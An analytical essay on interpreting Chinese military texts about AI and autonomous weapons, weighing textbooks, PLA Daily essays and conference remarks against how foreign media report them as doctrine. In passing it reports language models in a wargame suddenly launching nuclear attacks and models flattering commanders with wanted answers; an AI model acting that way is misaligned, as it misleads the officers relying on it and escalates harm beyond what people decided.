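None of the changes that Wuthnow identified between 2017 and 2020 specifies whether a person must be in, on or out of the loop. He was looking for what was new in the whole book rather than for autonomy, and he described the 2020 revision as less than a fundamental rethinking of China's strategy. Much of the new material, such as that on political work and logistics, has little to do with AI. The authors also added sections on strategic early warning and on naval operations far from China's coast, and thoroughly revised the chapter on the People's Armed Police.

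### Doctrine, teaching material or blueprint?

Specialists disagree about how much weight the books deserve, and some of them are talking about different editions.

Taiwan in Perspective's *People's Liberation Army textbooks Science of Campaigns 2006 and Science of Strategy* (2015) quotes Joe McReynolds of the Jamestown Foundation, who argued that the way AMS writes the *Science of Military Strategy* brings its account of network warfare close to "an authoritative consensus within the PLA". Outsiders should learn more from a text that many reviewers have passed than from one officer's essay.

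The argument is weaker for autonomy. Reviewers can reach a consensus because they agree, or because the wording is general enough that nobody objects. In 2021 Pollpeter and Kerrigan found PLA writers still disagreeing about intelligent warfare, so a consensus text from that period would probably avoid the points in dispute. Nearly every PLA theorist could accept, for example, the observation that wars are becoming more intelligentized.

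Wuthnow's label for the books, "doctrinal teaching materials", matches the way the NDU uses them, though it sounds evasive. If the books draw on the unpublished guidelines, as he suspects, a change between revisions can reveal a decision by leaders. A new standard phrase is much stronger evidence of such a decision than a general remark about naval research.

The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, who wrote a history of China's military strategy, holds a similar view. He says the Science of Military Strategy is not China's official policy, strategy or doctrine, but he takes it seriously because many prominent strategists wrote it together. Wuthnow's description of the 2020 text is consistent with this view.

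The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), part of the U.S. Air Force's Air University, translated the 2020 revision for its *In Their Own Words* series. On the page introducing the January 2022 translation, CASI calls the book a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. That description fits if it means that the book brings together what senior officers learn about strategy. But China's actual strategy is in the guidelines, and readers who find the book through CASI's page could easily mistake the textbook for the strategy.

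The strongest claims are in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), an article in the Journal of East Asia Security. Mayer, an American doctoral student, argues that the 2020 revision marks a decisive turn in PLA doctrine. In his reading, it makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict, "codifies" AI and autonomy as essential, and serves as a blueprint.

Mayer is right that the *Science of Military Strategy* gives intelligentization more attention than its predecessors did, and the postscript supports his view that the book treats it as the main trend. But his claim of a new dominant model is hard to reconcile with p. 185, which still describes informationized wars with intelligentized features, and the only new chapter is about logistics. "Codifies" is also the wrong verb for a textbook, especially since the CMC issued actual joint doctrine, the trial outline,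 about three months after the book came out.

Mayer claims that the book presents AI as a way to speed up centralized command decisions rather than to give subordinates more autonomy. Even if correct, this would not settle the question of human control, because it concerns which officers decide and not whether a person or a machine would pick a target. The claim may well be correct, since it fits the PLA's habit of centralizing command, but a reader cannot easily check it. Mayer cites the book without page numbers throughout, and for this claim he cites a 2022 work by Fravel that is missing from his reference list.

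Mayer also argues that the PLA faces fewer ethical limits than Western armed forces and could therefore field risky systems sooner. He compares the U.S. Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which is binding policy on autonomy in weapons, with a Chinese textbook and, for his point about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most mental tasks), a Chinese article from 2024. To compare like with like, he would need either the PLA's regulations or an American war-college textbook. An American textbook might not specify who has to approve a drone strike either, but that would not show that the United States had no policy.

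McReynolds, Wuthnow and Fravel can all be right, because a book can reflect a broad consensus and serve as a teaching text without binding anyone. Mayer's reading holds only if the PLA has also adopted what its professors teach, and he doesn't show that it has.

### What "can" meant in 2013

The best-documented misunderstanding of the series concerns nuclear weapons. The 2013 AMS edition says that China "can" launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. The Union of Concerned Scientists then reported that China could put its weapons on high alert so that it could launch them this way.

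The passage was alarming because it conflicted with how China was known to handle its weapons. Kulacki wrote in 2017 that China kept its warheads and missiles apart, under different commands. Crews trained to assemble them and prepare to launch after China had been attacked. The arsenal was small, and some Chinese strategists feared that a first strike could destroy all of it. Their American counterparts had told them in person that the United States would not rule out such a strike at the start of a war.

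China had two main ways to reduce the danger. It could build many more weapons, which Chinese experts told Kulacki would mean producing more plutonium, possibly resuming nuclear tests, and suffering serious economic and diplomatic harm. Or it could keep missiles ready and fire them as soon as it detected an attack. It would then need an early-warning system and perhaps better missiles, since one Chinese engineer said the existing ones were not designed for continuous alert.

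Launching on warning also raised the question of whether China would break its promise never to use nuclear weapons first if it fired its missiles before any enemy warhead had exploded. Chinese officials saw this difficulty, but many Americans tended not to, because they put little faith in the promise anyway.

Kulacki asked the authors what they had meant by "can." They were responding to an argument about China's no-first-use pledge, and meant that, in their view, China could launch on warning without breaking the pledge. They were not claiming that China had the technical ability to do so, or announcing that it intended to.

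The authors had not explained this because they were writing an assessment for China's defense establishment and political leaders, who would know the debate. They told Kulacki that they had not considered the effect on foreigners, though they presumably knew that foreigners might read the book. They also pointed out that AMS does not assess China's technical capabilities or announce policy.

Kulacki concluded that the conversation had confirmed the original report. I think that is generous, because the word "could" made the report's English sentence ambiguous in the same way as the passage in the book, and many readers would have taken it as a statement about China's capabilities.

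His account also has limits. He spoke to only some of the authors, about four years after publication. They were talking to a foreigner about nuclear weapons and had good reason to make the passage sound harmless. Still, their explanation fits his report that China's forces at the time were not set up to launch on warning.

The 2013 passage did show that strategists at the PLA's main research institute had considered launch on warning and did not think the no-first-use promise ruled it out. Since then, the U.S. Defense Department's annual reports have described China as moving toward that posture. The 2020 NDU edition added a section on strategic reconnaissance and early warning (pp. 217–219) and called these a "cornerstone of national security". Reading the 2013 sentence as existing policy would have been a mistake, but so would dismissing it as talk, because China later pursued the option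 it described.

The same ambiguity arises with autonomous weapons. Suppose that a future edition contained the sentence "unmanned systems can select and attack targets independently". This is an invented example, and the sentence could mean at least four things:

- Existing systems are technically able to do it. Test results or captured equipment would help to check this.
- Engineers will be able to build such systems. Research plans and contracts would be better evidence.
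- The authors think that international law and China's stated positions allow it. Their legal argument would show this.
- PLA commanders have permission to order it. Only a regulation or an order would establish that.

A headline writer would probably choose the last meaning, which a textbook is least able to support. Kulacki's case suggests asking whom the authors were arguing with when they wrote "can", and about what. The sentence is about law if they were answering lawyers, but about technology if they were answering engineers who doubted that the technology would work.

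Reassuring sentences need the same scrutiny. "Machines cannot replace the commander" might be a prediction that AI will never be good enough, a moral principle, or a report of a rule. If it is only a prediction, better software could prove it wrong, and the author might then be willing to let the machine decide.

### The edition made for foreigners

The 2013 edition may not have been written with foreign readers in mind, but the English edition that AMS published in Beijing in 2005 certainly was. *The science of military strategy* (2005) is a translation of the 2001 book. Its 504 pages include about 25 pages of Chinese military terms with English equivalents.

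A team at AMS translated *The Science of Military Strategy* into English. In a review for the *Naval War College Review*, Erickson noted that the two major generals who edited the book also advised the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group. He thought the book undoubtedly reflected important trends in Beijing's policy. But because the PLA had deliberately made it available abroad, he advised readers to consider what message the English version was meant to send.

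Erickson's advice does not mean that the English edition is false. Chinese officers had the Chinese original four years earlier, and anyone who could read both might catch a translator who changed the argument. The PLA's choice to translate a general work on strategy, while keeping its operations regulations in Chinese and out of public view, is more revealing. The glossary is useful because it records the English terms AMS preferred at the time. The book itself is too old to help with AI, since the Chinese text appeared 16 years before Xi's call to speed up intelligentization.

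An American military institute chose the 2020 revision and translated it with its own automatic system, so the PLA did not shape the English wording. Erickson's concern about a message to foreigners therefore applies less here, but a reader who wants to rely on a single word such as "can" or "control" needs to check the Chinese.

Outsiders may have to work with this book for some time. In October 2025, Mayer still treated the 2020 text as the current statement of PLA thinking. The book predates the spread of large language models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Mayer discusses alongside it, and it went to press before the CMC issued the joint operations outline.

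In 2021 Wuthnow was unsure whether AMS would publish another edition. PLA contacts had suggested to him that the two institutions might be dividing the work, with the NDU covering strategy and AMS covering the lower levels of warfare. If so, guidance on how a unit should use autonomous weapons is more likely to appear in AMS books on campaigns and tactics than in another *Science of Military Strategy*. Wuthnow also thought the joint operations outline might prompt the NDU to revise its *Science of Campaigns*, but Morris still knew of no successor in 2026.

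## What does an article in PLA Daily show?

*PLA Daily* comes out every day, so it covers subjects too recent for a 2020 textbook, such as chatbots that flatter the officers who use them. It is also still easy to access from abroad, so foreign reporters often use it to learn what "China's military" thinks about AI. They often find an essay by one or two officers. The editors approved the essay for print, but that commits the PLA to far less than adopting it as policy would.

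### How the newspaper is put together

PLA Daily first appeared on January 1, 1956. Shortly before its sixtieth anniversary, Xi visited the newsroom and told the staff that the army's newspaper must "bear the Party's surname" (Cao, Luan and Li, *坚持军报姓党坚持强军为本坚持创新为要*, Xinhua, 2015). He meant that the paper belongs to the Party and has to support its line. Its front page often mirrors that of *People's Daily*, according to Lingua Sinica, a website about Chinese-language media. Editors check what they print against Party and military positions, so a contributor could not use the paper to attack the Party's command of the army. But the Party has published no line on most questions about autonomous weapons, so the editors have more freedom there.

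How much official approval an item has depends on its format. The newspaper publishes editorials (社论) and commentator articles (本报评论员文章) in its own name, and these come closest to a public statement of the CMC's views.

Articles under institutional pen names are harder to attribute. One of the newspaper's pen names is Jun Sheng (钧声), meaning "voice of the military". China Policy's *Jun Sheng 钧声 on US arms sales to Taiwan* summarizes a typical piece, a fierce attack on a $2.2 billion American sale of tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. In Party and government offices, a writing team usually drafts such articles, and senior officials then suggest changes, according to China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022). In *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* (2013), Tsai and Kao collected the names of more than 20 writing teams and described the pen names as a code Party insiders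 use to identify whose views they are reading.

Gitter and Fang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, concluded that the pen names they investigated represent the views of the organ behind them. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* quotes a later paper in which Swaine demoted Zhong Sheng, the *People's Daily* pen name, to a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source. Even on Swaine's lower estimate, a Jun Sheng article about who may fire a drone would deserve more attention than an officer's signed essay on the same subject.

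A news report is as authoritative as the people it quotes. The Xinhua account of Xi's visit, for example, is good evidence of what Xi wanted the army's journalists to do. A story about a unit training with drones can be evidence of what the unit does, but reporters for an army newspaper have reasons to choose exercises that went well.

*PLA Daily* prints opinion columns on a separate page. On January 4, 2021, page 6 of *PLA Daily* (2021) was headed "August 1 Commentary" (八一评论), after the date of the PLA's founding. One columnist based a short essay on an unnamed leader's remark about the difference between preparing for war and preparing for the right war. In English, "a *PLA Daily* commentary" could mean a column like this or an unsigned article in the newspaper's name, and the two have very different standing.

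Most of the theoretical writing that interests foreign analysts of autonomy appears on page 7, the Military Forum (军事论坛), where officers and academics publish signed articles. On May 7, 2020, the forum page of *PLA Daily* (2020) listed the responsible editor and a public e-mail address, and it had a column called "Contending Views" (观点争鸣). The column was still there on February 9, 2023, when the forum page of *PLA Daily* (2023) ran an article on how staff officers should read maps and sort intelligence. An article has to interest the editors and be politically acceptable to appear on this page, but nobody has to agree to carry out what it proposes.

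In one article on the 2020 page, the author warned that as AI spreads from tactics to strategic decisions, human supervision could weaken greatly or even disappear. The warning comes in a list of dangers, under the heading "autonomy risk". The author also feared that faster decisions would tempt countries to strike first, and that a misjudgment by an autonomous system at the strategic level could be devastating. A reader who saw only the sentence about human supervision could easily mistake it for a plan.

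### One forum article, graded

PLA Daily published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, on its forum page on January 21, 2025. The article is about artificial general intelligence, though the usual Chinese term for this can also mean general-purpose AI. In 2026, a translator posted a full English version, made with AI assistance, on the internet forum LessWrong.

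The article belonged to a column called "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare", which had run to more than 70 installments by April 2023. The article appeared under a slogan from Xi, "Study Military Affairs, Study War, Study Fighting". The same slogan headed an essay on fighting with and against drones in *PLA Daily* on July 21, 2021, so it is a standing label and isn't evidence that Xi saw either text.

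The editors presented the article as an exploration, which would be an unlikely way to introduce a new regulation. In their introductory note, they ask how AGI will affect war and invite readers to think about the question with the authors. In an afterword, Ye Chaoyang cites the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. Ye ends by asking where AGI and intelligentized warfare are heading.

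Both authors work at the NDU's College of Joint Operations. Hu is a professor and senior engineer who has held the rank of major general, and he was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They teach senior commanders, so their opinions carry some weight, but they do not have the power to set rules for using weapons.

Rong and Hu organize the article around questions such as whether AGI will make war disappear, become the ultimate deterrent or change war's nature. They expect AGI to give autonomous weapons speed and the advantages of swarms, and to make attack easier than defense. They also expect new uncertainty. Better predictions might prevent some miscalculations but might also make leaders overconfident, and an advantage for the attacker would reward striking first.

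They ask whether people should be in the loop with full oversight or out of it with the machines fully autonomous, and answer only that this needs deep consideration. They also ask, "Can the authority to fire intelligent weapons be handed over to AGI?" They write that withholding this authority will make the deterrent effect much smaller, but that handing it over would leave decisions about human life to machines that have no relation to it. They add that large language models in a wargame "suddenly launched nuclear attacks", even from a neutral posture.

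Rong and Hu credit that experiment to Cornell University. According to the translator, the researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and a wargaming center at the Hoover Institution, while Cornell hosts the website where they posted their paper. News reports often made the same mistake. Rong and Hu reported the finding correctly, but their error suggests they worked from press coverage, and nothing in the article indicates secret PLA research.

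Later they come closer to an answer, writing that AI "must remain subject to human control" because people might misuse it in a moment of passion or impulse. The translator found this reasoning strange, and it is, because it uses human weakness as the reason to keep humans in charge. They also argue that AI needs human oversight because people train it, so it will always have some bias. They don't define control or say who would exercise it over a particular weapon.

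Readers can infer that two well-placed NDU teachers saw a conflict between deterrence and human control and preferred to keep some form of control, and that the editors were willing to let officers see the question asked openly. This is slight evidence that the PLA had no settled public answer in January 2025, and even weaker evidence about its classified rules. It is almost irrelevant to the drones the PLA already had, because the question was about giving authority to a machine as capable as a person.

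An editor could use the article's sentence about deterrence to support a headline that China's military is considering giving AI the power to fire, or its sentence about control to support one that the military insists on keeping humans in charge. Either headline would misrepresent two professors' essay as a position of the armed forces.

The translator makes a stronger claim for the article: "When Hu Xiaofeng writes about AGI in PLA Daily, it is not futurism." The translator bases this claim on Hu's career. Xi personally signed the order awarding Hu a military merit citation, and by 2020 officers had played Hu's audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times on the PLA's education platform. Given this record, Hu probably reaches many officers and knows much more than most essayists about what computer models can and cannot predict in war.

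The article is still speculative futurism, even though an expert helped write it. It is mostly about a technology that did not yet exist, and it consists largely of questions. The editors added an afterword that begins with a futurist. Hu's citation was for earlier work. Hu was the second of two named authors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the text Hu wrote.

The claim would be more convincing if related work had followed, such as a commentator article on the same problem, a textbook chapter or a research program on control of AGI weapons. The translator acknowledges that there was no visible follow-up to the article's discussion of AGI as a possibly uncontrollable technology. In 2025 and 2026, PLA writers on AI turned to practical matters such as procurement and using models from DeepSeek. There may have been secret follow-up work, but the translator offers no evidence of it. The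 translator also concludes that it seems wrong to assume China's "uppermost echelons" are not thinking strategically about AGI. That may be right, but an essay by two teachers at a military university can't show what the members of the CMC think.

### Headlines and bylines

Foreign news reports often give *PLA Daily* articles more authority than their bylines and venue justify. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?* covered an article from New Year's Eve 2024 about AI and human judgment. Liu Zhen of the *South China Morning Post* reported on two articles from 2026 in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* and *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Bill Gertz of The Washington Times (2026) wrote about a September 2025 article on air warfare.

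| Subject | Headline or opening words | Byline and venue in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?" (The Week) | No author; "an article" in *PLA Daily* |
| AI in the Iran war | "PLA Daily says" (Liu) | No author in the opening paragraphs; a "commentary" in *PLA Daily* |
| AI sycophancy | "China's military warned" (Liu) | No author in the opening paragraphs; "an article in PLA Daily" |
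| Air warfare | "An internal Chinese military report" (The Washington Times) | Chai Shan, in the public newspaper |

The Week's story is inconsistent about whose view it is reporting. It first says the Chinese military warned its own forces, then attributes the warning to an article, and later reports what "the Daily said" and what "the military prefers". The story relied on the *South China Morning Post*, so its readers were two steps away from the Chinese text. This distance matters because the wording is ambiguous. The Week reports that humans would plan, AI would execute and commanders would make the final decisions, but it doesn't specify whether commanders would decide on each strike or only on the plan.

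Liu's two reports give opposite impressions of the PLA's attitude to military AI. The article on Iran described the American and Israeli campaign as the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to target identification, planning and assessment. It called a rapid shift to military AI "inevitable" and urged the PLA to concentrate on battlefield awareness, including early warning. The article on sycophancy warned that models may give commanders the answers they want to hear. An officer who approves every strike on the advice of such a model is in the loop but may not be exercising much independent judgment.

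Liu calls *PLA Daily* the military's "mouthpiece", which fairly describes the newspaper but doesn't identify who wrote a particular article. In a headline, "China's military warned" can mean either that the military gave a warning or that someone warned it. The second reading is closer to what happened, since the article urged the PLA to protect itself from a fault in its own tools.

The Washington Times made the largest change by calling Chai's article an "internal" report on air warfare. In China, the authorities restrict internal documents to certain readers, so such a report might show what officers tell each other in private. But Chai's article appeared in a newspaper that has been distributed publicly since 1987. Gertz names the newspaper in his second paragraph, which contradicts the description in his first. He also describes Chai only as a military author who has written about air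 power before, and gives no post from which a reader could judge Chai's access to decisions.

In *How Will the Form of Air Warfare Change in the Future?*, Chai predicts that air combat will "inevitably" become intelligentized, with AI decision-making and management systems controlling clusters of uncrewed systems. Gertz's report presents these as PLA plans, but the concepts it attributes to Chinese development include "mosaic warfare", which came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Chai may have been describing where air forces in general, including the American one, are heading.

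This habit extends beyond writing about weapons. Pekingnology's *PLA Daily tells military to address one another formally* is about a short piece in which Hu Shuai and Wei Gaojie complained that soldiers use the wrong titles for one another. The headline presents their complaint as an instruction, but Pekingnology printed the writers' names and the Chinese title directly below it, so readers could correct the impression at once.

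Reposting can also obscure an article's source. The *People's Daily* website often republishes forum-style articles from *PLA Daily* in its military section, with a line naming the source. The site's opinion menu has separate links for editorials, commentator articles and pen names such as Zhong Sheng. A reader who arrives from a search engine may miss the source line and credit the article to the Party's main newspaper. The repost also omits the *PLA Daily* page or column where the article appeared.

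### When repetition means something

There is a serious argument for giving these articles more weight. CASI, which translated Chai's article, credited it with "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". PLA Daily is the CMC's own newspaper and would be unlikely to print an essay on the future of air combat that the CMC's leaders found objectionable. Officers who read the paper know this, so even an article by an unimportant author can show which ideas are safe to hold.

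The Washington Times left out CASI's qualifier to the phrase, "without necessarily being doctrinal". The imprimatur metaphor works if taken literally. A Catholic bishop's imprimatur permits a book to be printed and certifies that nothing in it contradicts the faith, but it doesn't mean the bishop agrees with the author. Rong and Hu's essay has the same imprimatur as Chai's. If one is orthodox, so is the other, and PLA orthodoxy then includes both AI systems that control swarms and the principle that AI must stay under human control. The two could be compatible only under a loose idea of control.

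*Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea*, a 2015 study, found that isolated articles by PLA commentators often lack authority, but that long-term trends in their writing can reflect shifts in official thinking. Its example was Lieutenant General Wang Hongguang, whose writing about North Korea became critical. The study also warned that these commentators had little influence on China's policy. A trend in their articles might therefore reflect a change made by others.

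Speed was one of two recurring themes in *PLA Daily*'s articles on AI in 2026. In July, *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* called for a leap in intelligentized command and control. In October, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will.

The other theme was the commander's importance. In November, *PLA Daily*'s *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argued that command was still uncertain and that AI had hidden the uncertainty in every link of the chain. On December 3, the *People's Daily* website reposted *PLA Daily*'s *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), about the skills commanders need in an age of algorithms. Its premise is that human wisdom is irreplaceable in decisions about war and that people bear the final responsibility. The New Year's Eve article had made much the same point almost two years earlier.

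*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Lim and Takagi, 2025) counts *PLA Daily* articles, but a large number of articles is not enough to establish an institutional line. Repetition suggests one when the writers work in different places and seem to have reached the point separately. Rong and Hu's essay also appeared on the websites of Xinhua, Sina and *Guangming Daily*, but it is still one essay. A regular column also produces repetition, because the editors of a series on intelligentized warfare need a new article on the subject for each installment.

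The theme should also keep appearing after the event that prompted it. A dozen articles on AI in the month after a war may show only that editors wanted to cover the war. The commander's final responsibility is a more persistent theme, since writers have raised it in connection with several subjects over at least two years. The evidence would be stronger still if the newspaper made the same claim in an editorial or a commentator article, because the claim would no longer depend on the standing of individual authors.

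By these tests, a reader can reasonably infer that the PLA wants its officers to adopt AI quickly and to keep thinking of themselves as responsible for the results. Both points are so general that almost any contributor could accept them. To infer something about weapons, a reader would need to see a much more specific claim repeated, such as that an operator must approve each attack on a crewed ship.

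The best evidence of a firm official line might be what the editors stop printing. They published Li Minghai's "out of the loop" prediction in 2019 and Chai's account of air combat under AI control in 2025. If such essays disappeared while articles on the commander's responsibility continued, a reader would have good reason to think that someone above the editors had decided the question.

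## How does a speculative essay come to be read as doctrine?

Much of the boldest Chinese writing on autonomous weapons appears outside *PLA Daily*, in academy journals, popular books on future war, interviews with defense engineers, conference speeches and comments by retired officers. None of it is doctrine, but when it comes to be read that way abroad, the cause is usually a small change of wording. A writer drops a "may" or replaces an author's name with "the PLA", and later writers copy the new version without checking the original essay.

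### Who the authors are and why they write boldly

Many of the theoretical essays come from teachers at military academies. Engineers and managers in the defense industry also publish papers and give interviews. In July 2017, for example, the English website of *People's Daily* quoted a defense-industry expert who thought war had entered an age of "OODA 2.0", in which machines gather information and help to analyze it. The expert expected AI to bring "OODA 3.0" later. Kania cites the story, whose headline was about China overtaking the West in air operations. The headline attributed this expectation to an "expert" only in its last word.

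Books on future war can go further. In 2015 the PLA's own publishing house published *Light Warfare*, in which three authors predicted that autonomous systems and directed-energy weapons such as lasers would together produce a new kind of war, with "zero-hour" attacks. Retired officers can be franker than serving ones, but their knowledge of current plans goes out of date, and a headline that gives only a general's rank doesn't show that the general has retired.

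These authors have good reasons to make bold claims. Academics need publications to advance, and an essay announcing a new era of war will attract more notice than one about maintaining radios. Funding may also be a motive. Kania expected the PLA's services to use the leadership's interest in intelligentization to compete for resources, and a military university or an arms company can do the same.

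Forecasting is also part of a theorist's job. In 2014 Xi called for "unceasing innovation" in military theory so that China could close the gap with the United States. PLA theorists have traditionally held that "technology determines tactics", which encourages them to start with a new machine and work out what kind of war it would produce. Optimism is also safer than criticism. As Bresnick noted, officers who openly criticize the PLA can damage their careers, whereas a wrong forecast about the 2040s would embarrass few people.

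Analysts still need the journals, because little else covers the subject in as much detail. For a paper on the PLA's adoption of AI, RAND (2026) collected more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Many journal articles make more modest claims than the ones that become famous. NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, describes Chinese articles in which AI predicts battlefield conditions and suggests improvements to a commander's plan. Some of the authors warned that current AI cannot completely replace people.

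In April 2016, *China Military Science* summarized a workshop on AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its implications for military command. The participants came from AMS, the NDU and the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main technical university. The summary is better evidence than any single essay that the PLA's institutions were taking the subject seriously, though people can discuss an idea at a workshop without agreeing about it.

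### A general's proposals, August 2026

Even a senior author writing in a leading journal may only be proposing an idea. In August 2026, foreign media reported on two articles in *China Military Science*. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, carried an account whose photograph and links suggest that it came from Bloomberg. If so, its readers are getting the Chinese arguments through English and then Ukrainian.

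Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote one of the articles. The university specializes in communications technology and the command of ground forces. Zhu argued that the PLA must gather and analyze huge amounts of combat data so that commanders can see the situation in real time. He said algorithms should produce the best plans and AI should automate decision-making in real time. He also wanted the PLA to use AI to get ahead of an enemy in psychological warfare, and treated "cognitive" warfare as the basis of advanced combat power.

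Scholars at Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology wrote the other article. They suggested that the PLA strengthen joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms and big data helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

InternetUA reported in its headline that the Chinese military "confirm" the leading role of AI in future wars. That word fits a fact or a decision, but Zhu was making recommendations. If the PLA already collected all the data he wanted and automated the decisions he had in mind, he would have had little reason to recommend it.

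Zhu's article does well on some parts of the checklist above. He is a serving general who runs a large institution, and Morris ranks the journal among the PLA's most authoritative periodicals. But Zhu trains officers and does not, as far as his post indicates, write the rules for using weapons. His university also works on the communications and command technology that he wants the PLA to develop, so he has an interest in promoting it, though he may well be right about its importance.

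It is also unclear which decisions Zhu wants to automate. They could include the choice of targets, or only matters such as which radio frequency to use and which drone should look at which hill. The scholars in the other article seem to leave the decision to commanders and have machines advise them. The two articles may be compatible, but readers are less likely to notice a possible conflict when a news story attributes both to Chinese military thinkers in general.

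According to the same account, Xi had called in July, at a Politburo study session, for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI. Xi's call has far more authority than Zhu's article, but the account describes it only in general terms. A reader could easily combine Xi's authority with the content of Zhu's article and conclude that China's leader wants machines to make combat decisions, though neither man said so.

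### The battlefield singularity

The "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human thought, is probably the best-known Chinese idea about autonomous warfare. Its path abroad starts with "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game", an essay by Chen Hanghui of the army command college in Nanjing. China Military Online, the PLA's news website, published it on March 18, 2016, three days after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol ended.

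Scharre translated the key sentence in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the book *Four Battlegrounds*. Chen predicted that AI and the integration of people with machines would make combat faster and faster, until the human brain could no longer cope and "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". Chen limited the prediction to "most" decision-making power, and in that sentence gave no date and did not attribute the idea to the PLA.

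In November 2017 Kania made the phrase famous by using it as the title of her report. In the summary she attributed the idea to "certain PLA thinkers". Her endnote for that sentence cites only Chen's essay, as do all three endnotes for her later, fuller account of the singularity. She had talked with PLA academics, so she may have had other people in mind.

She added several warnings in footnotes. Her use of "the PLA" did not imply that its leaders had a unified view. The PLA did not appear to have a formal strategy for AI, and technical officers probably saw the subject differently from commanders. PLA thinkers had no "coherent, consensus set of ideas" about AI in war. She thought they were especially unlikely to agree on taking humans out of the loop, but found it noteworthy that they discussed the possibility openly.

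Kania's main text is less consistent. On the page where she explains the singularity, "certain PLA thinkers" soon becomes "the PLA's speculation". Two pages later, she contrasts the American military's official position with a recognition "within the PLA" that future war could require taking humans out of the loop. This compares a policy with some officers' opinion. She explains her shorthand in a footnote, but people who quote a report rarely include its footnotes.

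Kania also cited Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, who instead thought that a hybrid of human and machine intelligence would be the highest form of future intelligence. Partly for this reason, she thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. Liu's remark doesn't settle the PLA's position either. But Chen's phrase is the one that spread, even though Chen held a post in an army college and Liu had much higher standing, with a post in the CMC's own organization.

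Other writers then changed the claim. Shephard Media's *China’s AI revolution threatens US*, a trade-press article about Kania's report, described China as a rising AI superpower that "could effectively destroy the American military by 2030". In Kania's summary, 2030 is the year by which China's leaders wanted their country to be the world's "premier innovation center" in AI. She warned that the United States might lose its technological lead, which is a much weaker claim than that China could destroy its military.

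Michael Peck's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare*, published in The National Interest, quoted Kania with the qualifier "certain PLA thinkers" intact. But it opened with "China's terrifying vision of future warfare", in which humans are "almost obsolete", and the headline omitted "almost". Most of this vision came from a single Chinese article, which the U.S. Army's Foreign Military Studies Office had translated in part. The article predicted that human fighters would "fade away from the first line of fighting", but also that implants, external skeletons and links between brains and computers would turn soldiers into "superman combatants", so it still gave humans a role in combat.

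Peck's story shows that keeping a hedge only in a quotation isn't enough. Readers reach Kania's "certain PLA thinkers" after the headline and first sentence have already presented the vision as China's.

Some readers repeated the claim without strengthening it. The China Aerospace Studies Institute reprinted Kania's summary with the hedge in place. Scharre, who had written the preface to her report, attributed the idea to "some Chinese military scholars", named Chen and Chen's college, and thought a singularity unlikely in the near or medium term. Scharre also noted that John Allen, a retired American general, and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain had described a similar future under the name "hyperwar". Foreign readers would be wrong to cite their article as American doctrine, for much the same reasons.

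Kania's report, Scharre's book, Peck's story and an American military institute's reprint all mention the singularity, but their evidence that anyone in the PLA holds the idea comes from Chen's essay or Kania's account of it. Even a careful reader could mistake them for four independent confirmations. Other Chinese writers did hold similar views, including Li Minghai, who made the "out of the loop" prediction in *PLA Daily*. But most of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey expected people to stay in command, so the singularity is a minority view within Chinese military opinion.

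### Zeng Yi at the Xiangshan Forum

A conference remark can also come to be read as doctrine, and there may be no published text to check it against. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) relayed a prediction by Zeng Yi of Norinco, a large Chinese arms manufacturer, that no people would fight on future battlefields. Zeng was speaking at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing in October 2018. China's defense ministry runs this annual conference and invites foreign officials and researchers.

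Claudio Bertolotti, an Italian delegate, gives a separate, milder account in *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare*. He identifies Zeng as vice-director general of the Norinco group and dates the speech to October 25. In his summary, Zeng expected AI to increasingly influence command systems and automatic systems to take a leading role, particularly in training and direct combat. The summary does not include the line about no people fighting.

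The two accounts are compatible, since Bertolotti was condensing several speeches and could easily have left out a striking sentence. Allen, an American researcher, was well placed to hear it, as START InSight's *The military applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion to Bertolotti's article, lists him among the forum's speakers. So Zeng probably said something close to what Allen reported. But neither account is a transcript, and an argument that depends on the exact words would need a recording or the Chinese text.

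The larger problem is that readers may take Zeng's remark as the view of China's leadership. In his report, which CNAS (2019) also published, Allen discusses the forum under the statement that "most of China's leadership" sees more military use of AI as inevitable and is aggressively pursuing it. The first speaker in that passage is Major General Ding Xiangrong, who held a post in the CMC's General Office and could plausibly know what the leadership thought. Zeng was a businessman whose company, Norinco, stood to gain if armies bought unmanned weapons. His remark is good evidence of what Norinco expected to sell, and perhaps of what it hoped foreign delegations would buy.

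Leonid Konik, the head of the Russian company ComNews Group, spoke in the same session as Zeng. By Bertolotti's account, Konik said that those who overlook ethics would take the lead on the battlefield. It would be odd to cite this as Russian government policy on autonomous weapons, and just as odd to cite Zeng's forecast as Chinese government policy.

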